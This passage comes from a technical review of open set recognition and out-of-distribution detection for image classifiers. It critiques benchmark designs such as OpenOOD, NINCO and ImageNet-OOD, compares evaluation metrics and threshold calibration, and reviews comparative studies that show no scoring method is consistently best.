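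The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the mistake was corrected. In 19 corrected settings, covering seven datasets, a detector given labelled examples of the unknown class reached AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector without such examples closed the gap. The difference was modest for memos, at 0.985 against 0.937 for the best detector without examples. It was much larger for newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware, which are close in subject to some known classes. There, the detector with examples reached 0.88 and the others stayed between 0.51 and 0.60.

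## How the methods are tested

Much of the evidence so far depends on which inputs researchers chose to treat as unknown, and a bad choice can make the results misleading. Most image experiments get their unknown inputs either by splitting one dataset or by bringing in another.

### Splitting a dataset or adding another

In the hold-out design, researchers train a network on some classes of a dataset and treat the rest as unknown. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists the usual versions. Researchers train on six of the ten digits and add the other four in the test, or train on 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet and add the other 180. They normally average the results over five different splits.

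In the cross-dataset design, researchers train a model on a whole dataset, such as CIFAR-10, and take the unknown inputs from other datasets, such as images of digits, textures or scenes. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) compares methods under both this design and the hold-out design, which it calls the standard-dataset setting. Research on open set recognition mostly uses the hold-out design, while research on OOD detection mostly uses the cross-dataset design.

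In the hold-out design, all the pictures come from the same source, so their style stays constant. Its weakness is that a few known classes don't show what counts as a new one, a problem Vaze and colleagues illustrated with Labradors and British Shorthair cats. In one common test, the known classes are airplanes, cars, ships and trucks, but bicycles count as unknown. The difficulty also depends on which classes are held out. Holding out cats while dogs are known should be harder than holding out ships.

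The cross-dataset design has a worse problem, because it changes the style of the images along with their class. A rule that measured only colour could separate handwritten digits from colour photographs. Its AUROC would be close to 1, but it would be useless for finding a new kind of animal among photographs.

In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested how far real detectors rely on style. They compared photographs of new classes with artistic versions of known ones. To make the comparison fair, they grouped both collections by distance from the nearest ImageNet picture, measured with a network that had not trained on ImageNet. At the same distance, energy and two feature-based methods, ViM and ReAct, detected the artistic versions better than the new classes, although an open set system needs to be better at detecting new classes.

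They also used sketches of known classes as the known inputs and photographs of new classes as the unknown ones. Confidence had an AUROC of 0.46 and energy 0.40, so both tended to rank a sketch of a familiar object as stranger than a photograph of an unfamiliar one. A picture of an ostrich shows the same effect on a small scale. After they zoomed in on it, the classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but its energy score, which had ranked the picture as more familiar than 99% of the new-class photographs, now ranked it as more familiar than only 84% of them.

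The most telling check used networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing, so the detectors should be unable to separate known images from unknown ones, and AUROC should be about 0.5. The detectors nevertheless flagged blurred images as unknown and accepted noisy ones as known. Cross-dataset results can therefore partly reflect image properties unrelated to what the classifier learned.

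### Openness and the Semantic Shift Benchmark

Scheirer and colleagues proposed a number for how open a test is, which they called openness. *Collective decision for open set recognition* (2018) writes it as

openness = 1 − √(2 · N_train / (N_test + N_target))

where N_train is the number of classes in training, N_target the number the system should recognise, and N_test the number that appear in the test, known and unknown together. Usually the system should recognise exactly the classes it trained on. With K known and U unknown classes, the formula then becomes 1 − √(2K / (2K + U)), which is zero when there are no unknown classes.

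For six known and four unknown digits, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%. For Tiny ImageNet with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, it is 1 − √(40/220), or about 57%. Researchers also vary openness within one dataset to change the difficulty. *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) kept 15 known classes of CIFAR-100 and raised the number of unknown ones from 15 to 85, which increased openness from 18% to 49%.

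The formula depends only on the number of classes, not on what they are. With six known kinds of garment and four unknown classes, openness is 13% whether the unknown classes are other kinds of garment or owls, ships, digits and trees, although other garments are harder to reject.

Vaze and colleagues measured how much this matters on ImageNet. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 raised openness, by the formula, from 18% to 59%, but made detection only about 0.6% worse. Choosing 1,000 unknown classes close in meaning to the known ones, instead of 1,000 distant ones, reduced AUROC by 5–6% with no change in openness. The small effect of adding classes is expected, because AUROC is an average over unknown inputs, and ten times as many random classes contain about the same mixture of easy and hard ones.

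The Semantic Shift Benchmark by Vaze and colleagues grades difficulty by how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. For ImageNet, it uses the tree of meanings from which the dataset takes its class names, in which an elephant is a placental, a mammal, a vertebrate and an animal. The distance between two classes is the length of the path between them in the tree. Vaze and colleagues added up each candidate unknown class's distances to all 1,000 known classes, sorted the candidates by this total, and took 1,000 classes each for the easy and the hard set. Because the total combines all the distances, a candidate can count as easy even though it is nearly identical to one known class.

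The bird dataset marks each picture for 312 visible attributes, such as a hooked bill or a yellow breast, and they described each species by how often each attribute appears. They treated 100 species as known and sorted the other 100 into 32 easy, 34 medium and 34 hard ones by their resemblance to the known species. They made similar splits for cars and aircraft. It is also clear what a new class is in these datasets, because every class is a bird species or a model of car or aircraft.

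### Known objects in the unknown pictures

A test of rejection assumes that the unknown pictures really are unknown. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked this for the collections that researchers commonly use with ImageNet classifiers. They looked through 400 random pictures from each and counted those that contained an object from one of ImageNet's thousand classes:

| "Unknown" test set | Pictures showing a known class |
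|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 53.4% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some of these errors come from overlapping class lists. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others come from what an individual picture happens to show, such as a plate next to a table knife, or a striped texture that is part of a zebra.

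About 41.6% of the pictures in the hard set of the Semantic Shift Benchmark mistakenly contain known objects, which limits the results a detector can get. If those pictures scored like ordinary known pictures, a detector that was perfect on the rest would have an AUROC of 0.584 × 1 + 0.416 × 0.5, or about 0.79, and an FPR95 of about 40%. This ceiling is rough, because many of the known objects are in the background, and those pictures should score lower than an ordinary ImageNet picture. Still, the AUROC of 0.75 that Wang and colleagues found for the maximum logit on this set probably understates how well the method detects classes that are really new.

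The errors also penalise good classifiers. In one picture, a flying fox hangs in front of some oranges. A strong network recognised the oranges confidently enough to accept the picture, which counted as a mistake. A weaker network took the animal for a squirrel monkey, but was scored as correct because its confidence was so low that it rejected the picture. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the faulty pictures from Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6% for confidence and by 33.2% for the Mahalanobis distance, so the errors had understated the difference between the two methods.

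Their replacement, NINCO (short for "No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes. They inspected every picture themselves, with a network's five best guesses on screen to remind them of ImageNet's thousand classes, and left out any doubtful case. They were also strict about names, leaving out Sumatran orangutans because ImageNet has a class called "orangutan", even though the class's scientific name covers only the Bornean species.

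Yang and colleagues wanted clean labels without a change of style, so they took the 31,807 pictures in ImageNet-OOD from the larger ImageNet collection, which was gathered in the same way as the thousand known classes. They first removed every class above or below a known one in the tree of meanings, such as "frozen dessert", which includes the known class "ice cream". They then removed all living things, because their placement in the tree is inconsistent. Cattle, for example, aren't listed under "herbivore". Finally, they spent 20 hours choosing 637 classes that people can tell apart from the known ones by eye, and six more hours looking for mislabelled pictures.

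NINCO and ImageNet-OOD have different weaknesses, so it makes sense to use both. NINCO's pictures come from several outside sources, so Yang and colleagues suspect hidden differences in style. The random networks scored about 0.5 on ImageNet-OOD, which confirms that it avoids most of these differences. However, the six hours spent on its 31,807 pictures work out to less than a second each, and it can't test whether a system notices a new animal. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes both collections among its test datasets.

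How good a method looks can depend on the collection used to test it. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.879 and confidence had 0.846. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit had 0.805 and confidence had 0.798.

### OpenOOD

Researchers used to pick their own test sets, and some reported results only on those where their method did well. OpenOOD is a shared collection of code and tests meant to end this. The first version covered 35 methods and nine tests, four with held-out classes, four across datasets and one for anomaly detection. It divided the unknown images in the cross-dataset tests into near unknowns, which differ from the known images mainly in class, and far unknowns, which also differ clearly in style. Its creators removed images of known classes from the unknown sets, including 1,207 from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR-10 test.

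Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, extended it to ImageNet and to large pretrained models such as CLIP. Two of its four standard tests look like this:

| Known data | Near unknowns | Far unknowns | Unknowns for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, scenes | 20 other classes of Tiny ImageNet |
| ImageNet | Semantic Shift Benchmark (hard), NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O | Separate part of OpenImage-O |

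ImageNet has a thousand known classes, which makes it hard to say which unknown classes are near them. Zhang and colleagues therefore assigned datasets to the near and far groups by how well existing detectors did on them. "Near" here means "difficult for current methods", so detectors do poorly on the near group partly by definition. The near group also includes almost all of the hard set in which Bitterwolf and colleagues found many known objects.

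Version 1.5 adds a "full-spectrum" test, which includes pictures of known classes in unfamiliar styles among the known inputs. If dogs are a known class, for example, a detector loses points for rejecting a blurred picture of a dog. This brings the cross-dataset design much closer to what open set recognition requires, because a method can no longer do well just by rejecting everything that looks odd.

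### Scoring labels and rejections together

AUROC gives full credit for accepting a T-shirt that the system labels as a boot. Dhamija and colleagues designed the open-set classification rate curve to count both parts of the task. For every threshold θ on the confidence, it uses two shares:

- the correct classification rate, which is the share of all known inputs that have the right label and a confidence of at least θ;
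- the false positive rate, which is the share of all unknown inputs whose confidence in some known class is at least θ.

The curve plots the first against the second as θ varies. The system accepts every input at the curve's right-hand end, where the correct classification rate equals ordinary accuracy. Dhamija and colleagues adapted the curve from face recognition, where a system must detect that a person is on a list and identify that person.

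Suppose a classifier receives five garments and four unknown inputs. It labels three garments correctly (R) and two wrongly (W). Two scores rank the nine inputs from most to least familiar, with U for an unknown input:

| | Ranking | AUROC | Correct classification rate with no unknowns accepted | With one unknown accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score A | W W R U R R U U U | 0.90 | 20% | 60% |
| Score B | R R R U U W W U U | 0.80 | 60% | 60% |

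Score A has the higher AUROC because it ranks more garments above the unknown inputs. But the garments it ranks highest are the ones with wrong labels. Score B is never worse on the curve, and it is far better for a user who must reject every unknown input.

When Yang and colleagues counted every known picture as one to accept, the maximum logit was slightly ahead of confidence on ImageNet-OOD. When they counted known pictures that the model mislabelled as ones to reject, confidence was ahead, with an AUROC of 0.869 against 0.841. The two scores ranked the new classes almost identically, so the maximum logit's lead in the first test came from ranking mislabelled known pictures as more familiar than confidence did.

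AUROC can also mislead because it averages over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Bisgin and colleagues trained a network on breeds of dog and tested it on vehicles, devices and food:

| Score | AUROC | Correct classification rate at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.969 | 14% | 50% | 66% |
| OpenMax | 0.920 | 28% | 55% | 62% |

Here the maximum logit is the best choice for someone who can tolerate one false positive in ten, and OpenMax is the best choice for someone who can tolerate only one in a thousand. No single number, including the AUROC, can show that the choice depends on how many false positives are tolerable.

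Some researchers reduce the curve to one number, the area under it. Bisgin and colleagues object that the curves of different methods cover different ranges. Softmax probabilities can be so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, and no threshold can then separate those inputs. In their hardest test, so many unknown inputs had a confidence of exactly 1 that no threshold brought the false positive rate down to 1%.

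### What a threshold does in use

A working system needs a threshold chosen before the unknown inputs arrive. The usual choice accepts 95% of known inputs, and setting it requires only a held-out sample of known data. This choice does not determine how many unknown inputs the system will catch.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are unknown, and its score has an FPR95 of 60%. Of the 100 unknown inputs it accepts 60 and catches 40. Of the 9,900 known inputs it wrongly rejects 5%, or 495. It therefore makes 535 rejections, and only about 7% of them are right. The same score looks very different when unknown inputs are more common:

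| Unknown share of inputs | Unknowns caught | Knowns wrongly rejected | Rejections that are right | Unknowns among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 495 | 7% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 400 | 450 | 47% | 6.6% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 250 | 89% | 39% |

AUROC and FPR95 are identical in all three rows. In the first row, a person checking the rejected inputs would look at about 13 to find one unknown input, and the system would still accept most of the unknown inputs. Some of the 495 rejected known inputs would have received a wrong label, so rejecting them is not entirely a loss.

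### Seeing the unknowns in advance

A test can also give a method information that it wouldn't have in real use. The clearest case is tuning on the test data, as researchers did with ODIN and several other methods. Zhang and colleagues instead set aside unknown images for tuning, from classes that don't appear in the test. They also point out that the first version of OpenOOD mistakenly used negative training examples that shared classes with the test unknowns, which turned detection into ordinary supervised classification. Even in version 1.5, the tuning images come from the same sources as some of the test images, so a method could still adapt to the style of those sources.

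Results from Bisgin and colleagues indicate how large this leak can be. They trained one network on a set of dog breeds alone, and another with further breeds as negative examples and the entropic loss. On new pictures of those further breeds, the AUROC of confidence was 0.70 for the first network and 0.92 for the second. On other four-legged animals, which neither network had seen, it was 0.77 and 0.82. Testing only on the classes used as negative examples would therefore have shown a gain of 0.22, compared with 0.05 on new classes. To avoid this problem when choosing settings, Dhamija and colleagues suggest training with half of the negative classes and checking the settings on the other half.

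Pretraining is a less obvious way for unknown classes to leak into training. Researchers who use images of birds or cars normally start from a network already trained on ImageNet, which contains some of the same classes, so the network may have learned an "unknown" bird before the experiment begins. Vaze and colleagues avoided this overlap by starting from a network trained on unlabeled photographs of places. The overlap can hardly be avoided with a broadly trained model such as CLIP or DINOv2.

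Whether this counts as a leak depends on what the test is for. If a company will use CLIP to sort photographs of everyday objects, CLIP's earlier training on owls is an advantage that the test should include. But the result isn't evidence of how CLIP would handle something nobody had photographed before.

### Setting thresholds for plankton

Biologists use cameras and classifiers to count plankton, but the cameras also record bubbles, fibres and species outside the training data. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition*, studied how to set a rejection threshold for such a system. They used three image collections, two from the Baltic Sea and one from a Swiss lake, each with 10 to 41 known classes. Each classifier was a new last layer on top of DINOv2. The researchers used some of the unknown classes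 to choose the threshold and kept the others for the test.

The classifiers labelled more than 96% of known plankton correctly, but they also assigned a confidence above 0.9 to between 28% and 50% of the unknown images. The mistakes were also systematic. On the first collection, the classifier labelled most bivalves as gastropods, so a sample full of bivalves would look like a bloom of gastropods.

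Biologists want to know the composition of a sample, so Chen and colleagues measured the error in the estimated composition. They drew artificial samples of 500 images and compared the true and estimated shares of every class, counting "unknown" as a class. The distortion is half the sum of the absolute differences. If a sample is really 60% copepods, 30% water fleas and 10% unknown, and the estimates are 50%, 25% and 25%, the distortion is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.15.

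They then compared several rules for choosing a confidence threshold. The F1 rule picks the threshold that maximises a standard measure balancing missed unknowns against false alarms.

| Rule, applied to validation data | Baltic zooplankton | Baltic phytoplankton | Lake plankton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 95% of knowns | 0.135 | 0.154 | 0.121 |
| Best F1 for detecting unknowns | 0.498 | 0.271 | 0.153 |
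| Reject 95% of unknowns | 0.695 | 0.424 | 0.522 |
| Least distortion in validation samples | 0.118 | 0.142 | 0.120 |

All the numbers in a column come from the same classifier and score. On the zooplankton, confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under every rule, while the distortion ranged from 0.12 to 0.70. The rules that put the most emphasis on rejecting unknown inputs caused the most distortion, because they also rejected so much known plankton that common species seemed to have disappeared.

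The third rule also shows how badly a threshold chosen on validation data can transfer to the test data. Chen and colleagues report that rejecting 95% of the unknown zooplankton also rejects 31% of the known. But the threshold they chose on the validation data gave a distortion of 0.695, nearly all of it from missing known species, which means it rejected more than two thirds of the known zooplankton. The unknown classes used for validation were probably harder to tell from the known ones than those in the test.

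Chen and colleagues' own rule, which minimises the distortion in validation samples, did best in all three columns, and on the zooplankton it came close to the 0.116 of the best threshold in hindsight. It did only modestly better than accepting 95% of knowns, and hardly any better on the lake plankton. The rule also needs validation samples that resemble future samples. When they drew samples in the proportions of the original zooplankton data, about 10% of the validation images were unknown, compared with 71% of the test images. Most of the unknown test images were of a single organism the classifier had never seen, and the threshold no longer worked well.

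## What comparative tests have found

Researchers can test the positions in the dispute by comparing several scores on the same inputs. If predictions leave out information about novelty, scores based on features should do better than scores based on predictions. If a good classifier is enough, the choice of score should matter little once the classifier is accurate. A method that works in general should still work on other datasets, including data other than the photographs researchers usually use to develop these methods.

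### Predictions against features

Mundt, Pliushch and colleagues (2019), in *Open Set Recognition Through Deep Neural Network Uncertainty*, compared a threshold on entropy with extreme value rejection, the distance test used in OpenMax. They applied both to three kinds of network:

- a standard classifier;
- a variational classifier, which turns each image into a probability distribution over 60 internal numbers, so that repeated samples from it give varying predictions;
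- a generative network, which adds a decoder that has to rebuild the image from the same 60 numbers.

They set the thresholds of both methods to accept 95% of known validation images, so no unknown images influenced the choice. The table gives the share of foreign images that the networks trained on Fashion-MNIST rejected:

| Network | Score | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers |
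|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Entropy | 38% | 24% | 18% |
| Standard | Distance | 63% | 39% | 31% |
| Variational | Entropy | 51% | 44% | 29% |
| Variational | Distance | 67% | 47% | 32% |
| Generative | Entropy | 55% | 49% | 39% |
| Generative | Distance | 91% | 93% | 89% |

The large difference between the first and last rows comes from changing both the score and the network. On house numbers, changing only the score raises the rejection rate from 18% to 31%, changing only the network raises it to 39%, and changing both raises it to 89%. The distance test seems to need features that keep enough information to rebuild the image, which agrees with Garrepalli's results for a network trained to reconstruct its inputs.

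Repeating predictions with dropout narrowed the gap. With 50 dropout runs, the share of inputs rejected using the variational classifier's entropy rose from 51% to 92% for the digits and from 29% to 48% for the house numbers. The distance test on the same network with dropout rejected 95% and 59%, so for the digits, dropout made far more difference than the choice of score.

The result also depends on the known classes. When Mundt and colleagues trained the standard network on handwritten digits, entropy alone rejected between 85% and 94% of the inputs from each of six other datasets. It did better than the extreme value distance test on four of the six, including the CIFAR-10 photographs, where entropy rejected 91.1% and the distance test 87.6%. These results contradict their statement that the distance test outperformed prediction uncertainty in all cases, although it did do better in most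 of the other comparisons.

The more accurate the standard network was on its own dataset, the more foreign images its entropy rejected. The network trained on clothing was 93.4% accurate and rejected 18–51% of foreign images. The one trained on house numbers was 97.3% accurate and rejected 63–74%, leaving out handwritten digits, and the one trained on handwritten digits was 99.4% accurate and rejected 85–94%. Defenders of better classifiers could cite this pattern, which Vaze and colleagues' correlations would lead us to expect, but three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the foreign images were not quite the same each time.

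Handwritten digits have to be left out of the second case because they belong to the same ten classes as house numbers. An open set system trained on house numbers should accept a handwritten 7 and label it "7". The entropy test on the standard network rejected 19% of the handwritten digits, while the distance test on the generative network rejected 71%. The study counts those rejections as successes, although they are mistakes in open set recognition. Since all its other foreign images also differ in style from the known ones, the study can't show whether the distance test detects new classes or just new styles.

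Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, tested two kinds of unknown input separately. They used eight collections that each contain one kind of image, such as satellite pictures or microscope images of tissue. They held out about a third of the classes in each and trained networks on the rest. The unknown inputs were either images from the held-out classes or images of a different kind altogether, such as digits, textures and chest X-rays.

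With a ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.91 on images of a different kind from the known ones, compared with 0.81 for confidence. On the held-out classes, which looked like the known ones, the averages were 0.72 for the Mahalanobis distance and 0.73 for confidence, so the feature-based score no longer had an advantage.

The averages hide large differences between collections. The next table uses the reverse of FPR95 as defined earlier. It gives the share of known images that a system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the unknown ones, so lower is still better:

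| Known images | Different kind, confidence | Different kind, Mahalanobis | Held-out classes, confidence | Held-out classes, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 20% | 6% | 76% | 75% |
| Colon tissue | 53% | 13% | 59% | 41% |
| Satellite pictures | 50% | 14% | 41% | 51% |
| Food | 64% | 52% | 75% | 77% |

The clothing row uses Fashion-MNIST, the dataset of the 2019 experiment. Both scores can detect unrelated pictures, such as an owl, without rejecting too many familiar garments, though the distance does it better. Detecting most garments of a new type with either score would mean rejecting three quarters of the familiar ones. In the satellite row, confidence did worse on pictures unrelated to satellite imagery than on new types of land use, which is hard to explain if low confidence is a general sign of unfamiliarity.

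Yang and colleagues explain the weakness on foreign images by what training on a single kind of image removes. Every training picture of colon tissue has the same staining and magnification, so these properties can't help the network tell one tissue type from another, and training gives it no reason to represent them. They measured how many directions the features really use with the effective rank,

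r = exp(−Σᵢ vᵢ log vᵢ)

where vᵢ is the share of the features' total variance along direction i. If the variance were spread equally over five directions, r would be 5. The network for colon tissue had 2,048 features and six known classes, and its effective rank was 5.2. In six of the eight collections, the effective rank was close to the number of classes.

Their theory predicts that both distances and logits become insensitive to foreign images under these conditions. The experiments fit this prediction better for logits than for distances. Foreign images usually differed slightly from known ones in the neglected directions, and the Mahalanobis distance gives such differences more weight because known images hardly vary there. The last layer gives little weight to those directions, so the logits barely reflect the differences.

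Richer features alone do not solve the problem either. Using features from DINOv2 without any training on the known classes, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.996 on images of a different kind but only 0.62 on held-out classes. On colon tissue, a threshold that caught 95% of the images of new tissue types also rejected every known image. DINOv2's features represent very well that an image shows stained tissue, but they apparently don't capture which differences between tissues matter.

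Yang and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the class and the part of DINOv2's features that does not distinguish the classes. On the same reversed measure, where lower is better, this reduced the Mahalanobis distance's average from 26% to 14% on images of a different kind and from 70% to 59% on held-out classes. The averages for confidence fell from 51% to 42% and from 73% to 67%, respectively. On held-out classes, the change to training made more difference than the choice between the two families of scores.

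The evidence favours the critics fairly strongly for unknown inputs of a different kind, but neither side for new classes of a familiar kind, which are the main concern of open set recognition. A decisive version of the 2019 comparison would train its three networks to equal accuracy on seven types of garment, then test both scores on the other three types and on photographs. If the generative network's distance test still rejected far more of the new garments than entropy did, style could no longer explain the advantage.

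### Does the best method stay the best?

A developer who reads that one score beat another on ImageNet would like to know whether to expect the same elsewhere. Roady, Hayes and colleagues (2019), in *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?*, give an early reason for doubt. They trained one network on 500 of ImageNet's thousand classes and another on 217 of the 434 types of scene in the Places collection. The unknown inputs were random noise, images from the other collection, or the held-out half of the same collection. These are some of the AUROCs after ordinary training:

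| Score | ImageNet network, Places images | ImageNet network, held-out classes | Places network, ImageNet images | Places network, held-out classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.823 | 0.785 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| ODIN | 0.906 | 0.852 | 0.499 | 0.474 |
| OpenMax | 0.792 | 0.741 | 0.797 | 0.625 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.592 | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.714 |

In Roady and colleagues' tests, ODIN was the best of these scores on ImageNet and the worst on Places, where it was no better than chance. The Places result contradicts the conclusion in their abstract that ODIN's two techniques perform best on large datasets regardless of how the network was trained.

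Roady and colleagues link the poor results on Places to accuracy. The ImageNet network labelled 78% of known images correctly and the Places network only 55%, and scores taken directly from the output seemed to follow accuracy closely. Networks of different depths but similar accuracy also detected unknown inputs about equally well. This supports the case for better classifiers, although scenes may also be harder than objects for other reasons. ODIN's settings are another possible cause. The researchers chose every method's settings using random noise as the unknown input, which avoids tuning on the test data but may produce settings that suit noise better than photographs.

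A method can be overrated if it is tested on the same kind of unknown inputs it was trained to reject. Training an ImageNet network with photographs from Places as negative examples raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.823 to 0.910 on Places images, but only from 0.785 to 0.795 on held-out ImageNet classes.

The same study bears on the argument about open space. Roady and colleagues trained a small network on digits, with only two features so that they could draw its decision regions, and then gave it pictures of clothes. Few of the pictures fell in the infinite regions that a confidence threshold accepts. Most fell around the origin, much as Dhamija and colleagues had found with Devanagari characters. In such a network, a method's behavior near the origin matters more than whether it bounds the space far away. OpenMax, which bounds the region it accepts in feature space, had a lower AUROC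 than confidence on ImageNet and a higher one on Places.

In a large comparison, Bisgin and colleagues found that the ranking of methods can also change within ImageNet, depending on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones. They combined three ways of training with five ways of scoring: confidence, the maximum logit, and the open set methods OpenMax, the Extreme Value Machine and PROSER. The Extreme Value Machine measures how far the examples of a class are from those of other classes, and PROSER retrains the network with artificial unknowns made by blending features of two known classes.

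The table gives the share of known images that a system accepts and labels correctly when it accepts 10% of the unknown ones. In the easy test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are vehicles, devices and food. In the hard test, the known and unknown classes come from the same broad categories.

| Score, ordinary training | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 55% | 54% |
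| Maximum logit | 66% | 52% |
| OpenMax | 62% | 55% |
| Extreme Value Machine | 59% | 52% |
| PROSER | 59% | 52% |

Every alternative beat confidence on the easy test, with the maximum logit ahead by 11 percentage points. On the hard test, all five methods scored within three points of one another. Training with negative examples did little to change this pattern. Under the entropic loss, the score for confidence rose from 55% to 67% on the easy test but only from 54% to 57% on the hard one. Bisgin and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested reasonably improves on a confidence threshold when known and unknown classes are similar.

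This conclusion needs qualifying for very strict thresholds. On the hard test, rounding prevents ordinary confidence from reaching a false positive rate of 1%. The maximum logit reached that rate while still accepting and correctly labelling 21% of the known images. Part of this advantage comes from numerical precision, but a user would still notice it.

The ranking again depends on the measure. On the hard test, the maximum logit had a higher AUROC than confidence (0.836 against 0.801), although it did worse on the measure used in the table.

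The more elaborate methods also need tuning, and Bisgin and colleagues found no clear trend in which settings were best. They tuned the Extreme Value Machine on the negative classes. On the easy test, at a false positive rate of 1%, it correctly labelled 31% of known images with ordinary training but only 3% with the entropic loss, even though that loss improved most of the other scores. OpenMax worked well with the entropic loss, correctly labelling 36% of known images at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 17% for confidence on the same network. A specialised method can therefore be worth the extra effort when the unknown inputs are quite different from the known ones and almost none can be accepted.

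Changing the network can also change how the scores rank. *Open Horizons*, a class project at the University of Arizona, kept three pretrained networks fixed and trained only a new last layer on six CIFAR-10 classes, treating the other four as unknown. The nearest-neighbour score is the average distance from an input to its five closest training examples in feature space.

| Score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | CLIP |
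|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Energy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.88 |

The two distances were near chance with ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and slightly better than energy with CLIP. Energy was the most consistent across models. Even with CLIP, it worked better at a strict threshold. When both scores were set to catch 95% of the unknown images, energy kept 62% of the known ones and the Mahalanobis distance kept 48%.

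I would not put much weight on the exact figures. The study used only one choice of known classes, and CLIP had probably been trained on many pictures of the "unknown" frogs and horses. ResNet-50 also did poorly compared with a network that Vaze and colleagues had trained for the task, which reached an AUROC of 0.94 on CIFAR-10.

Other studies support the view that the best method depends on the network and dataset. In the benchmarks of *CORE* (2026), scores computed from logits were the most consistent across network designs, and feature-based scores had the largest gap between convolutional networks and transformers. In Yang and colleagues' tests on satellite pictures, catching 95% of the new types of land use with a fine-tuned DINOv2 meant rejecting 76% of known pictures when using confidence, and 37% when using the Mahalanobis distance. With ResNet-50, confidence was slightly ahead, but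 the difference was smaller than the variation between choices of held-out classes. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also notes that no method has consistently beaten its competitors on every dataset and network.

Energy performs steadily across networks but not across subjects. Wisell and Sekeh used CLIP throughout and moved from everyday photographs to colorectal tissue, where energy and confidence did worse than chance. The Mahalanobis distance was worse than energy on every set of photographs, but it fell less on colorectal tissue, from an AUROC of 0.93 on photographs of plants and animals to 0.80. On a collection of stomach tissue, none of the nine scores they tested did much better than chance.

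It is not clear why the scores were reversed on colorectal tissue. The known types included muscle and the connective tissue around tumours, and the unknown ones included mucus and cell debris. If CLIP's features make some known types hard to tell apart, the classifier would be unsure about ordinary known images, but it could confidently label an unknown type that resembled only one known type. This would be an extreme case of the confusion between label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty that Li and colleagues describe. The experiment did not test this explanation.

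SABRE, the system Wisell and Sekeh propose, chooses among detectors for each new setting. It measures the AUROC of each detector, A, on a small labelled sample from that setting and gives the detector the weight

w = max(0, 2A − 1)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.6, and one with an AUROC of 0.5 or below gets a weight of zero. Three language models then select which detectors to run on each image and combine the results.

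On colorectal tissue, an unweighted average of all nine detectors had an AUROC of 0.69, because the reversed scores partly cancelled the good ones. The weights raised it to 0.79. SABRE reached 0.76 while running fewer than three detectors per image. Random selection with the same weights reached 0.77, so the language models' choices did not measurably improve accuracy here, and the improvement came from the labelled sample. The best single detector had an AUROC of 0.80, but identifying it would also require a labelled sample.

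Fifty labelled images were enough, but half of the sample in the main experiments consisted of unknown images from the same three tissue types that SABRE then had to detect. Seeing the unknowns in advance may be realistic for a hospital that can collect examples of what its classifier gets wrong, but the experiments leave open how to choose a detector for tissue that nobody has yet labelled. For example, confidence had an AUROC of 0.30. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.70, but one could not tell from the known images alone that it should be reversed.

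Together, these tests are strong evidence against any fixed ranking of scores, as the impossibility results of Fang and colleagues would suggest. They also give some support to the advice to improve the network first. In *Open Horizons*, switching from ResNet-50 to CLIP improved detection with the confidence score far more than any change of score improved detection with ResNet-50. On colorectal tissue, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images improved every detector, although confidence remained among the weakest.

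A useful next experiment would have researchers choose a score as a developer must, using only known data. They would fix one score and its settings for each network, and other people would then pick the unknown classes, across many subject areas. The researchers would report how far the chosen score's AUROC fell below that of the best score in hindsight. A developer who had picked the energy score for its results on photographs would have lost 0.36 on colorectal tissue. If some simple rule for choosing a score usually kept this loss close to zero, the lack of a universal ranking would hardly matter in practice.

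### Tests outside the standard photographs

*A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues, 2026) applied open set recognition to electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical signals from the scalp. Doctors use EEGs to identify the type of an epileptic seizure, which affects the treatment. Some types are too rare for a classifier to learn, so a system in a hospital will eventually receive recordings of a type it was not trained on.

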